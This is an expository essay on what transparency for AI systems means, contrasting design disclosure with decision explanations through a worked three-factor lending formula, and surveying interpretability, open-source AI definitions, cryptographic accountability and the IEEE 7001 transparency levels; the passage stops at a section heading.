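# Defining transparency for AI systems: what to disclose, what to explain, and why a standard is hard to specify

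## What it means to disclose a system and to explain a decision

Transparency is among the most common demands that governments, standards bodies and companies make of artificial intelligence. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count in which transparency was the most frequent principle across 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world. Some people who ask for transparency want facts about a system as a whole, such as its training data or how often it makes mistakes. Others want to know why the system made a particular decision, such as turning down one person's application.

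Transparency can be defined as giving true, relevant information about an AI system to someone who can use it. This definition covers both disclosing a system and explaining a decision. *AI transparency in financial services*, from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines transparency slightly more loosely, as stakeholders having access to relevant information about a system. Access is a weaker condition because a person can have access to a file of ten million numbers and learn nothing from it.

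### Who asks, and for what

Which information is relevant depends on the audience. Chen describes the main audiences in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, the record of a 2024 meeting of officials, companies and academics in Singapore. Users of an AI product need to know that they are dealing with AI, roughly what it can do, where it fails and whom to contact when something goes wrong. Deployers, the organisations that build a developer's model into their own products, need much more detail about the data and the model's structure, partly because they may retrain the model on their own data. Regulators want evidence that a system complies with the law, such as rules on privacy, discrimination and safety.

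People affected by a decision may never use the system themselves. In Chen's example, Alice applies for a loan and is refused without being given a reason, so she cannot tell what to improve before she applies again. If a bias in the training data caused the refusal, nobody finds out, and the bias continues to affect other applicants. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), adds two more audiences in *What goes into an explanation?*: the staff who have to pass an explanation on to the person concerned, and the external auditors who check the system. Accident investigators work backwards from one event, so they need a record of the system's inputs that day as well as an account of how its developer built it.

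Information about a system that is useful to one of these groups can be useless to another. Ostmann and Dorobantu (2021), in *AI in financial services*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, imagine a bank customer who wants to know how a 3% pay rise would affect her eligibility for credit. A regulator checking whether the bank's system performs well and complies with the rules may have no use for the answer.

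### Knowing the code without knowing why

In a program written by hand, the reasons for an answer are in the code. If a programmer writes a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income, an engineer can later point to that line.

To make a trained model, the developer instead writes a program with many adjustable numerical settings, called parameters, and then runs a training procedure. The procedure feeds the program a series of examples, such as past loans with a record of who repaid. It compares each output with the known answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nobody chooses the final values. If the developer had trained the same program on a different bank's loans, it might make quite different decisions even though its code would be identical.

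The makers of a system can know its code and still not know why it gives an answer. According to *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, a system's capacity to make decisions emerges from the interaction of its code with complex training data, and even its designers may be unable to understand it. Larsson and Heintz conclude that when a system learns a discriminatory pattern, a reviewer who reads the code is very unlikely to find it.

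Publishing the parameters as well does not solve the problem, because people may still be unable to interpret them. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and it varies widely between models. Ostmann and Dorobantu give the simple example of a credit score equal to 200 plus half of a person's weekly income in pounds. A reader can tell from this formula what the model takes in, how it calculates a score, and what it would take to reach any given score (for 600, an income of £800 a week). Many of the models that banks have traditionally used are longer but can be read in the same way. With a complex model, an expert can usually still list the inputs, but it may be impossible for anyone to tell how the model gets from them to an output, or what would produce a particular output.

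Analysts then have to work indirectly. PyKale's *System transparency*, part of a machine learning course that follows the Turing Institute framework, describes two popular tools, LIME and SHAP. Both vary the input values and record how the output changes, so an analyst can use them without seeing the model's internals. According to the course, such methods cannot fully replace a model that people can read directly. Researchers still have to test whether the results are true of very large models.

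Information about an opaque system can still be useful. Chen reports a comparison with aspirin. Doctors prescribed it for a very long time without fully understanding how it works, and patients needed to know the dose and the precautions.

### The system as a whole and the single case

The main demands for transparency are for *design disclosure* and *decision explanations*. Design disclosure is information about the system as a whole: its purpose, data, training, architecture (the structure of the model), tested capabilities and known limits. A decision explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output in a particular case.

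Disclosing a system and explaining a decision differ in timing as well as content. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), an article on European data protection law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi separate explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of "specific decisions". Before anyone applies for credit, a company can describe the kinds of data its scoring system considers and what lenders will do with the score. It can tell an applicant which facts about her the system used, and how much weight each one had, only after a decision. The dispute over whether the law entitles her to that second explanation has since reached the courts.

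Other writers categorize transparency differently, which regularly causes confusion. Ostmann and Dorobantu distinguish process transparency, which concerns how people designed, built and now run the system, from system transparency, which concerns the logic by which the system turns inputs into outputs. In a summary of Ostmann and Dorobantu's report, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists four levels of information about process: what people did at each stage, the procedures they followed, the governance arrangements in place, and whether the work kept to accepted norms and standards.

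Process transparency does not correspond to design disclosure, nor does system transparency correspond to decision explanation. A published scoring formula is information about the system's logic, but it belongs to design disclosure because it describes the system as a whole. An explanation of one decision may also need some process information. PyKale's *Process transparency* gives the example of a loan applicant who knows the scoring logic but not what the lender entered about her, so she cannot discover that the lender had her income wrong.

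The ICO's split between "process-based" and "outcome-based" explanations comes closer. Process-based explanations show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using a system, while outcome-based explanations give the reasoning behind one result in everyday language. For example, an organisation would describe the sources of its training data in a process-based explanation, and the data it used about the person affected in an outcome-based one.

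The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, covers both disclosure and explanation in one of its AI principles, but separates them in the commentary. According to the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, transparency means first of all telling people when AI is in use, and also enabling them to understand how a system is built, trained and operated. It does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which the OECD thinks are often too technical to help and may be trade secrets. Explainability means enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it, well enough to challenge it. The OECD is more cautious about explainability, warning that requiring it can reduce accuracy, privacy or security and place a heavy burden on small firms.

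In the OECD's terms, transparency roughly means disclosing a system's design and giving notice that AI is present, while explainability roughly means explaining its decisions. Other sources use the terms differently. PyKale's *Machine learning transparency* uses "explainability" for information about a system's logic in general, and Gilbert + Tobin say people often use it as a synonym for transparency. A company that promises "explainable AI" may therefore be promising a model people can read, a letter explaining the decision to each rejected customer, or neither.

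Under the OECD text, an organisation can explain an outcome by giving the main factors, the determinant factors, the data and logic behind the result, or the reason why a similar-looking case turned out differently. These alternatives can lead to different answers, as the following example shows.

### A lender's formula, published in full

Suppose that a lender scores every applicant like this, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

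score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 10 × years in current job

The lender approves anyone who scores 100 or more. An applicant earns 40, owes 10 and has been in his job for 3 years. His score is 80 − 30 + 30 = 80, so the lender refuses him.

Suppose the lender has also published the formula and the pass mark, and the formula is simple enough to read. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi observe that when a company fully discloses a simple linear model, people can in principle predict the rationale for a decision before the company makes it. This applicant could have predicted the refusal, but he could not have worked out *the* reason for it from the formula.

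One way to give an applicant a reason for a decision is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the standard reference, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it and see what to change for next time. A counterfactual explanation describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, without describing the inside of the model, so it can be used even when nobody understands how the model works.

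The refused applicant is 20 points short. Three single changes would each have closed the gap:

- an income of 50 instead of 40 (10 more, at 2 points each);
- a debt of 3.33 instead of 10 (6.67 less, at 3 points each);
- 5 years in the job instead of 3 (2 more, at 10 points each).

All three statements are true, and so are any number of combinations, such as 5 more in income together with 3.33 less in debt. Wachter and colleagues expect a decision to have many counterfactuals. Their ideal is the "closest possible world", the smallest change that reverses the outcome, but they add that several varied counterfactuals will often help a person more than the closest one.

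To find the smallest change, someone has to decide how many dollars of income equal a year of employment. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the usual statistical method scales each factor by how much it varies in the lender's own data, so two lenders with different customers can get different answers. They imagine one lender for whom a year of employment corresponds to $5,000 of income and a competitor for whom it corresponds to $10,000. Under the same approval formula, the refused applicant needs either $10,000 more income or two more years in the job. For the competitor, the income change is smaller because it equals only one year of employment. For the first lender, the two changes are equal. If a year were worth less than $5,000, the employment change would be smaller.

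The closest change on paper may also be a poor guide to what the applicant should do, because an action that changes one number usually changes others too. Barocas and colleagues make this point with the same two factors. Suppose the applicant is told that he needs an income of 50 and finds a new job that pays it. His years in the job fall to zero, so he now scores 100 − 30 + 0 = 70, which is lower than before. If he had stayed in his old job for another year and got a rise of only 5, he would have scored 90 − 30 + 40 = 100 and passed. The explanation was accurate, provided that everything else stayed the same.

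### The main reason depends on the comparison

Perhaps the applicant wants to know what counted most against him, rather than get advice. The usual tool for that is feature attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the inputs, relative to a chosen baseline. For a linear formula, the method subtracts the points the applicant earns on each factor from the points the baseline case earns. This arithmetic is easy once a baseline is chosen, but choosing one is difficult.

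American lenders face that choice routinely, because US credit law requires them to give the principal reasons for a refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), accepts more than one way of choosing those reasons from a credit score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or compare the applicant instead with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either of these.

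Suppose the average applicant earns 50, owes 8 and has 4 years in the job, and a typical applicant who just passes earns 41, owes 4 and has 3 years.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant (40, 10, 3) | 80 | −30 | 30 | 80 |
| Average applicant (50, 8, 4) | 100 | −24 | 40 | 116 |
| *Shortfall against the average* | **20** | 6 | 10 | 36 |
| Applicant who just passes (41, 4, 3) | 82 | −12 | 30 | 100 |
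| *Shortfall against the bare pass* | 2 | **18** | 0 | 20 |

Income is the main reason for the refusal and debt ranks last when the applicant is compared with the average applicant. If the comparison is with an applicant who just passes, debt becomes the main reason, income hardly matters and length of employment is not a reason at all. The lender could truthfully send either letter. The letters also match different items on the OECD's list of alternatives. A lender that reports the "main factors" by comparison with the average applicant will name income, while one that explains why a similar-looking applicant got the loan will name debt.

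I can't call either baseline the correct one, because they answer different questions.

Comparing this man with the average applicant shows how he differs from credit applicants in general, while comparing him with someone who barely passed shows what separated him from people who got credit. Barocas and colleagues draw a similar distinction between principal reasons and counterfactuals. Principal reasons are for an applicant who deserves to know what weighed against him, whether or not he can change it, and counterfactuals are for one who is planning his next application. A counterfactual that picks out the easiest thing to change could hide that a decision depended largely on something unchangeable, such as race. This matters in the US because the rule on giving reasons is part of an anti-discrimination statute.

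The toy lender makes the problem look milder than it is because its formula has only three factors. The CFPB suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and this lender could name every factor that fell short without exceeding four. A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs has to choose which reasons to name. The letter can also give very little detail. Under the CFPB's comment, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

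Barocas and colleagues worry about how lenders will use this freedom. Real lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so a counterfactual has to target a particular rate. A lender could let the applicant choose the rate, choose one it thinks suits him, or choose the one that earns it the most money. The applicant would have trouble telling which the lender had done.

### Working back from an explanation to the design

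Explaining a decision can likewise reveal little about the system. Suppose the lender keeps its formula secret and tells the applicant only that an income of 50 would have got him the loan. A lender that approved everyone who earned 50 or more, and ignored debt and employment, would have given him the same explanation, so he cannot tell that his debts counted or that leaving his job would hurt his chances. He also doesn't learn where the lender's data came from or how often its scores are wrong.

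Additional explanations reveal more of the model, and in this small example three are enough to reveal the whole approval rule. Suppose the applicant receives all three single-change statements and knows that the lender adds up weighted factors. An extra 10 in income has the same effect as 6.67 less debt or 2 more years in the job, so the weights on income, debt and years in the job must be in the ratio 2 to 3 to 10. Each change brings him exactly to the pass mark, so he can also work out the threshold. A complex model would take far more questions, but Barocas and colleagues see the same risk in proposals to give people many varied counterfactuals or interactive tools for trying out changes. More useful explanations reveal more of the model, so firms that want to protect a trade secret or prevent gaming will resist them.

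At a minimum, they propose that decision-makers disclose how they generate explanations. For the lender, that would mean publishing the baseline and the scale along with the formula. The applicant could then work out which reason the lender would give him and which reasons a different comparison would have produced. People could still dispute whether the lender had picked the right comparison.

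## What complete transparency would require

Suppose the lender with the three-factor formula publishes the formula, the pass mark, the baseline it uses to choose reasons, and the program that does the arithmetic. An outsider could still ask for the loan records from which the lender chose its weights, or for proof that the clerks used the published formula. "Complete transparency" has no agreed definition, and the main candidates differ widely. It could mean releasing everything needed to rebuild and run a system, or building a model that a person can follow. It could also mean knowing the algorithm, the code and what happened on a particular run, or having proof that the operator followed a rule, even a secret one.

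### Releasing everything

The open-source movement has long held that a full release of ordinary software includes the source code, because that is the form in which a programmer would change the program. A full release of a trained model requires more than the source code.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer has to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe where all the data came from and how it selected, labelled and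 filtered them, and must list the data that others can download or buy, but it does not have to release the data.

The open source movement split over whether a definition of open source AI should require developers to release training data. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, argues that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process of building a system without stronger rules on releasing its training data. According to him, the OSI refused to require the data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. He would have published the text as recommendations rather than as a definition. He is unsure whether freely licensed training data are the only acceptable answer, and expects finding an answer to take at least a decade.

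The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had defended the clause while it was still a draft. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* gives the example of the Pile, a public dataset used to train a family of models called Pythia. The Pile went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, although sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. If the definition required the data, it would be unclear whether Pythia was open source only in Japan, or whether it had stopped being open source on the day the dataset disappeared. Some training methods never create a central dataset. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds the case of patients who agree to let developers use their records for medical AI but not publish them.

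These are good reasons for not making publication a condition of the label, but they don't make a description equivalent to the data. A researcher who has the original data can remove one source, retrain the model and see what changes. With only a description, she has to run that experiment on a similar dataset. She also can't check whether the description is true, or whether a particular person's records were in the data. The definition gives no measure of "substantially equivalent" either, and two credit models could be equally accurate on average but refuse different people.

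Openness and transparency are different properties. When the OSI tested its draft definition on existing models, Llama, Grok, Falcon and Mistral failed because their developers did not share information about their data. BLOOM and StarCoder failed because their licences restricted how people could use them, which doesn't affect how much anyone can find out about them.

Few prominent developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, covers sixteen notable releases that are "open" in the sense that anyone can download the weights (the learned parameters). None came with the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires. Some developers publish far more than the weights. Mozilla's introduction describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, and Spanz and Praas (2025) report that the Swiss model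 Apertus, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 came with much fuller training recipes than usual. Full release is therefore feasible, but the best-known developers mostly choose not to do it. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition for software, told FOSS Force (2025) that most AI vendors do not accept the OSI's authority on this.

The OSI treats open source as a single threshold, while the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades systems in three tiers, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). Under both approaches, the release describes the system as the developer published it. A bank that downloads an open model may add its own instructions, filters and pass mark, and each of these can change a customer's result without changing the model's weights. An outsider who wants to reproduce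 the bank's decisions needs those settings too.

### Following the model

Even a person who has all the files may be unable to understand how the model works. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that researchers regularly called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of understanding, which concern the whole model (*simulatability*), its parts (*decomposability*) and its training procedure (*algorithmic transparency*).

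A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's formula takes three multiplications and a few additions. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word or piece of a word it produces. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 32 years to get the first word.

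Size matters more than the type of model. Lipton argues that linear formulas, lists of rules and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, because a formula with a huge number of terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human abilities are limited, so people can only disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude.

Decomposability requires that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The lender's formula seems to pass, since anyone can see that a year in the job is worth 10 points. Lipton warns that such weights can be fragile. In a model that predicts flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. An accurate weight can also mislead people about its cause. Lipton describes a model that rated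 pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. They did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, means understanding the learning procedure well enough to prove things about it. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton's scheme but uses the term differently, calling a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. The lender's formula meets this second definition regardless of how its weights were produced.

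A developer often cannot maximise all three properties at once. Lipton notes that a linear model may need heavily processed inputs to match a neural network's accuracy, and people can't easily say what those inputs mean. The linear model's training procedure is then better understood, but its inputs are less meaningful than the network's. Where only a complex model performs well, insisting on one that people can follow reduces accuracy, which in medicine could mean worse care. Lipton also points out that human decision-makers have none of these forms of transparency. We accept a doctor's stated reasons without tracing the activity in her brain. People's stated reasons can mislead, however, and Lipton gives the example of university admissions, where talk of "leadership" has sometimes disguised discrimination.

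### The algorithm, the code and the run

Tracing the calculation for a single case may reveal little about the rest of the system. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a program may have one very simple path, such as one straight to an error message, among many that nobody can follow. Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

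The lender's published formula provides functional transparency. But suppose the lender's programmers wrote code that ignores part-years, so that someone who has been in a job for 2 years and 11 months gets 20 points instead of 29. Only a person who understands the code would find that error. If the lender enters the wrong income, the mistake shows up only in the record of that run.

Creel's cases come mostly from science. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and discovered coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, which reading the program would not reveal. Creel also puts biased data under run transparency. Scores that predict reoffending often use a person's number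 of arrests, and if police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the arrest data carries that bias into the scores.

Creel argues that having one of these kinds of knowledge does not guarantee having the others. An engineer can trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to a picture and still not know why those responses produce the right answer. Conversely, she may know the algorithm a climate model is supposed to implement but be unable to map its code because programmers have patched it for years.

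For AI systems, I would divide run transparency again, because a trained model has at least two kinds of run, and an operator could keep excellent records of one and none of the other. Training happened once, on millions of examples, while the run that matters to a refused applicant is the model's assessment of her application on the day she applied.

On this account, complete transparency needs all three kinds of knowledge, but Creel thinks one is often enough for a given job. Google researchers once generated images of the features a network used to identify dumbbells, and many included forearms, probably because most of the training photographs showed someone lifting the dumbbell. The engineers could add pictures of dumbbells without people and retrain the network without knowing which of its artificial neurons responded to arms. Researchers have since developed more detailed ways of looking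 inside models, but the reliability of these methods needs separate testing.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

If people can't follow a large model, perhaps a program could check it for them. An inspector would give the program any AI system, name a behaviour, and learn for certain whether the system could ever show it.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a checker for programs in general. It applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

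The proof relies on an earlier result. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose that someone has a checker that can tell whether any given lending program ever refuses anybody. Take any program P and any input x, and write a lending program that works like this:

1. Run P on x, ignoring the applicant.
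2. If P stops, refuse the applicant.

This lending program refuses somebody exactly when P stops on x, so the checker's verdict on it would answer Turing's question. No method can answer this question for every P and x, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it takes one line to prove that under the lender's formula, a rise in income can never lower any possible applicant's score if everything else stays the same, because the weight on income is positive.

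The theorem also doesn't apply to most trained models, because its proof relies on programs that might run forever. A fixed neural network takes inputs of limited size, stores them with limited precision, performs a set number of steps and stops. With enough time, anyone could answer any precise question about its outputs by trying every input.

Checking every possible case is easy for the lender. If income and debt are whole numbers of thousands up to 1,000, and years in the job go up to 50, there are 1,001 × 1,001 × 51 cases, or about 51 million, which a laptop can check in seconds. A language model that recognises 50,000 different words and word pieces has 50,000^100 possible inputs that are 100 pieces long. That is about 10^470, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Analysts can sometimes avoid checking every input by proving something about a whole class of inputs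 at once, as with the weight on income, but such proofs get much harder as models grow.

The obstacle for a fixed network is therefore the amount of computation required. Bryson, in *Transparency is not binary*, describes this kind of limit as combinatorics: computation takes time, space and energy, so nobody can ever know everything about a system. Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when an AI system writes and runs programs, because an inspector then has to predict what arbitrary programs will do. Even a perfect checker would need a precise question, such as "Does this system ever refuse someone who earns over 50?" rather than "Is this system unfair?"

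### Reasons for keeping some of it secret

Some objections to complete transparency concern harm rather than difficulty. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) gives tax audits and airport security as examples. If the authorities published exactly how they choose whom to examine, tax cheats and terrorists could make themselves look harmless.

Lipton describes a milder version in credit scoring. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same as before. Her score goes up, although she is no more able to repay. A published rule can also lead to real improvement. If the refused applicant reads the lender's formula and pays off his debt, he becomes a safer borrower. Publishing a rule does the most damage when people can easily change what the system measures without changing what the measurement stands for.

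Privacy is a problem because much of the information is about other people. The lender cannot publish the loan records its model was trained on without exposing past customers. Kroll and colleagues note that even the outcome of a decision may be sensitive, as when someone has been selected for a tax audit. But showing an applicant her own file exposes nobody else, so the problem is mainly with public disclosure.

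Companies also invoke trade secrets. Kroll and colleagues accept that commercial secrecy can be legitimate, but it causes problems, especially when a public body buys the system. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, point out that public agencies often depend on private technology whose details the developer treats as a business secret. This makes it hard to work out who is responsible when the system makes a mistake.

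Full access to a model helps an attacker search for inputs that fool it, but disclosure can also improve security. The OSI argues that a company building on someone else's model needs information about the training data to check whether anyone has tampered with that data.

Most of these objections are to publication and apply less to showing the same material to an inspector who keeps it confidential. Bryson suggests that a company's public documents could link directly to the code they describe. Only trusted people, such as regulators, could follow the links and check them, so everyone else would have to trust these inspectors.

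### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Kroll and colleagues offer a way to rely less on trust. They point out that publishing a rule does not show that anyone followed it. A traveller whom security staff pull aside may wonder whether the rule picked her or an official did so on a whim, and she cannot find out by reading the source code. They want operators to be able to prove that they applied the same rules in every case, a property they call *procedural regularity*. Two cryptographic tools make this possible even when the rule is secret.

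A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope on public display. A lender takes the text of its rule, adds a long random number, runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the result. Nobody can feasibly recover the rule from the fingerprint, and the lender cannot feasibly find a different rule that matches it. Without the random number, a rival who knew the form of the rule and the pass mark could compute the fingerprint for every plausible set of weights and see which one matched. With three whole-number weights between 1 and 100, there are only a million sets to try.

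The other tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical. A colour-blind man doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

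The lender could combine the two tools as follows:

1. Before it accepts applications, it publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. For each application, it publishes a commitment to the applicant's data and gives her the means to open it, so she can check that her income is right.
3. It sends her the decision, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces that decision.
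4. She runs a public checking program on the proof. If the lender had used a different rule for her, it could not have produced a proof that passes, except by an absurdly unlikely fluke.
5. If a court later orders the lender to reveal the rule, the fingerprint shows whether it has handed over the right one.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* summarizes a talk about a protocol of this kind, which produces an audit log whose integrity the public can verify. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) extend the idea by showing how the designer of a set of rules, for example for an auction, can keep the rules secret and still prove that they give participants the promised incentives. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies similar methods to government records that officials handle under secret rules.

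The refused applicant gets assurance that the lender applied the same rule to him as to everyone else, but he does not learn why it refused him or whether the rule is any good. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. Their methods can also show that a rule ignores a given attribute, such as race, but the rule can still rely on facts that correlate with that attribute.

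Edward Felten, one of Kroll's co-authors, distinguishes transparency from accountability in a post reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*. He calls an algorithm transparent if the public knows what it is, and accountable if a sceptical member of the public can verify afterwards that a particular output was correct. An operator can achieve either without the other, so a claim to *complete* transparency would have to include both.

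The proofs also take a lot of computation. According to an undated research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one popular type takes too much to be practical for a job as large as training a model. The summary also describes a method that combines several techniques and needs less computation.

### Where the system ends

Even if a company overcame all these difficulties, Ananny and Crawford would still doubt that it had achieved what people want from transparency. In *Seeing without knowing*, they criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it.

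Aula and Erkkilä note that if a company showed users all the personal data in an AI system, the sheer volume could hide what is relevant to the algorithm. Someone who does find a problem may still be unable to act on it, because existing law may not cover the harm and most citizens lack the knowledge or money to challenge a decision. These limits are a strong reason not to treat disclosure as the whole of accountability, but a weaker reason not to disclose, since people can hardly contest a practice they don't know about.

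It is also unclear what the company would have to make visible. Aula and Erkkilä draw on the geographer Louise Amoore, who argues that people and machines in an AI system constantly change how they interact, so no single origin would explain an output. Even a perfectly transparent algorithm can cause problems when an organisation combines it with particular data in a particular setting.

The boundary of an AI system can be drawn widely. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, includes the hardware, the energy it uses, the working conditions of the people who make and maintain it, and the system's hidden effects on its users, such as how constant use of satellite navigation affects a person's ability to find their own way. An environmental regulator might want to see a lender's electricity bill, though it would be no use to a borrower who was refused a loan. A company can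 disclose everything on a list that someone else has drawn up, as the OSI's definition shows, but without a list, "everything about the system" has no definite contents.

### Enough for a purpose

Many philosophers reply that transparency should be measured against a purpose. Creel recommends identifying the kind of knowledge a task requires and pursuing that. Under more specific proposals for "moral transparency," a given audience must have enough understandable information to judge how a system supports or conflicts with the values at stake. For the lender, that might mean disclosing error rates for different groups of applicants and the reasons for choosing the three factors, but not the program's source code.

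Bryson defines transparency as the extent to which a population can understand a system. Her practical test is whether people can tell, when something goes wrong, who was at fault, whether the damage was deliberate or negligent, and at what stage it happened. A system could pass this test even if no one could simulate it.

This approach explains why demands for complete transparency so often stall, but it makes the choice of purpose very important. A lender that decides its letters are meant only to help people reapply can leave out anything that would help them sue. Aula and Erkkilä describe defining transparency as a power struggle in which companies, developers and citizens appeal to openness for different ends. A definition can state the chosen audience and purpose, as the engineering standard IEEE 7001 does by setting transparency levels for different groups, but stating them does not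 show that the choice was fair.

Conceptual analysis can show that publishing a rule does not prove that it is used, and that knowing an algorithm is different from knowing what happened on a particular occasion. It can also identify promises of "full transparency" that don't specify what they cover. But a bank needs evidence about people and about the system in use to learn whether its customers understand its letters, or how much fraud would follow if it published its formula.

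Purposes also change after an operator has decided what to disclose. *What is transparency?*, from the university course Ethics of AI MOOC, observes that when a system has made a mistake, telling someone how to get a different decision is not enough. Investigators may then have to perform an "autopsy" on the algorithm, and they may need a fact that nobody had thought relevant. An operator that plans for this would keep far more information than it publishes, including the exact version of the model, its settings and the inputs to each decision.

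## Technical standards that grade or list transparency

Engineering standards let an industry decide before an accident which records to keep for investigators. Two of these standards deal with the transparency of AI in general. IEEE 7001-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, grades a system separately for each audience. ISO/IEC 12792:2025, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), lists kinds of information that a company could disclose but does not grade systems.

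### Five audiences, five scales

*IEEE P7001* (2021), an explanation of the IEEE standard by people who helped draft it, defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and come in a form meaningful to the recipient.

Under this definition, a lender is not transparent if it publishes a false account of its scoring model or gives a refused applicant ten million parameters. The condition about causes makes the definition narrower than some others. It excludes a system's energy use, for example, because that doesn't help explain a decision. The drafters treat explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can follow, whereas the OECD defines the two separately.

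The standard covers robots and vehicles as well as software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. It has five audiences:

- users;
- the general public, including bystanders;
- agencies that certify systems as safe;
- accident investigators;
- lawyers and expert witnesses.

The refused loan applicant doesn't fit easily into any of these groups. The lender's staff are the users, and he is more than a bystander. He probably counts as a member of the public, but the lowest levels for the public concern recognising a machine as a machine and knowing what data it records.

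Each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that a system can achieve). The drafters give short versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
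| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "Why did you just do that?" | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A function that answers "What would you do if...?" | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
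| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' scale is cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has to meet levels 1 to 3. This mostly follows from what the levels require, since a log can't contain the reasons for decisions it doesn't record. The users' scale is not cumulative, because its levels describe separate features. A company can offer a simulation instead of a written manual, or offer both.

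An investigator can therefore learn much more from a single number than a user can. If a robot's highest level for users is 4, it can answer "what if" questions, but it may have or lack each of the other three features, which leaves eight possibilities. An assessor has to list every level the robot meets for its users.

The cumulative scale also has a drawback, because level 3 requires a robot both to record its decisions and to use an existing format. In 2021 the drafters noted that cars had such a format but robots in general did not yet. A robot that logged all its decisions and reasons in its maker's own format would stay at level 2, even though its log would be far more useful to an investigator than one containing only inputs and movements.

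### Testing whether a feature is present

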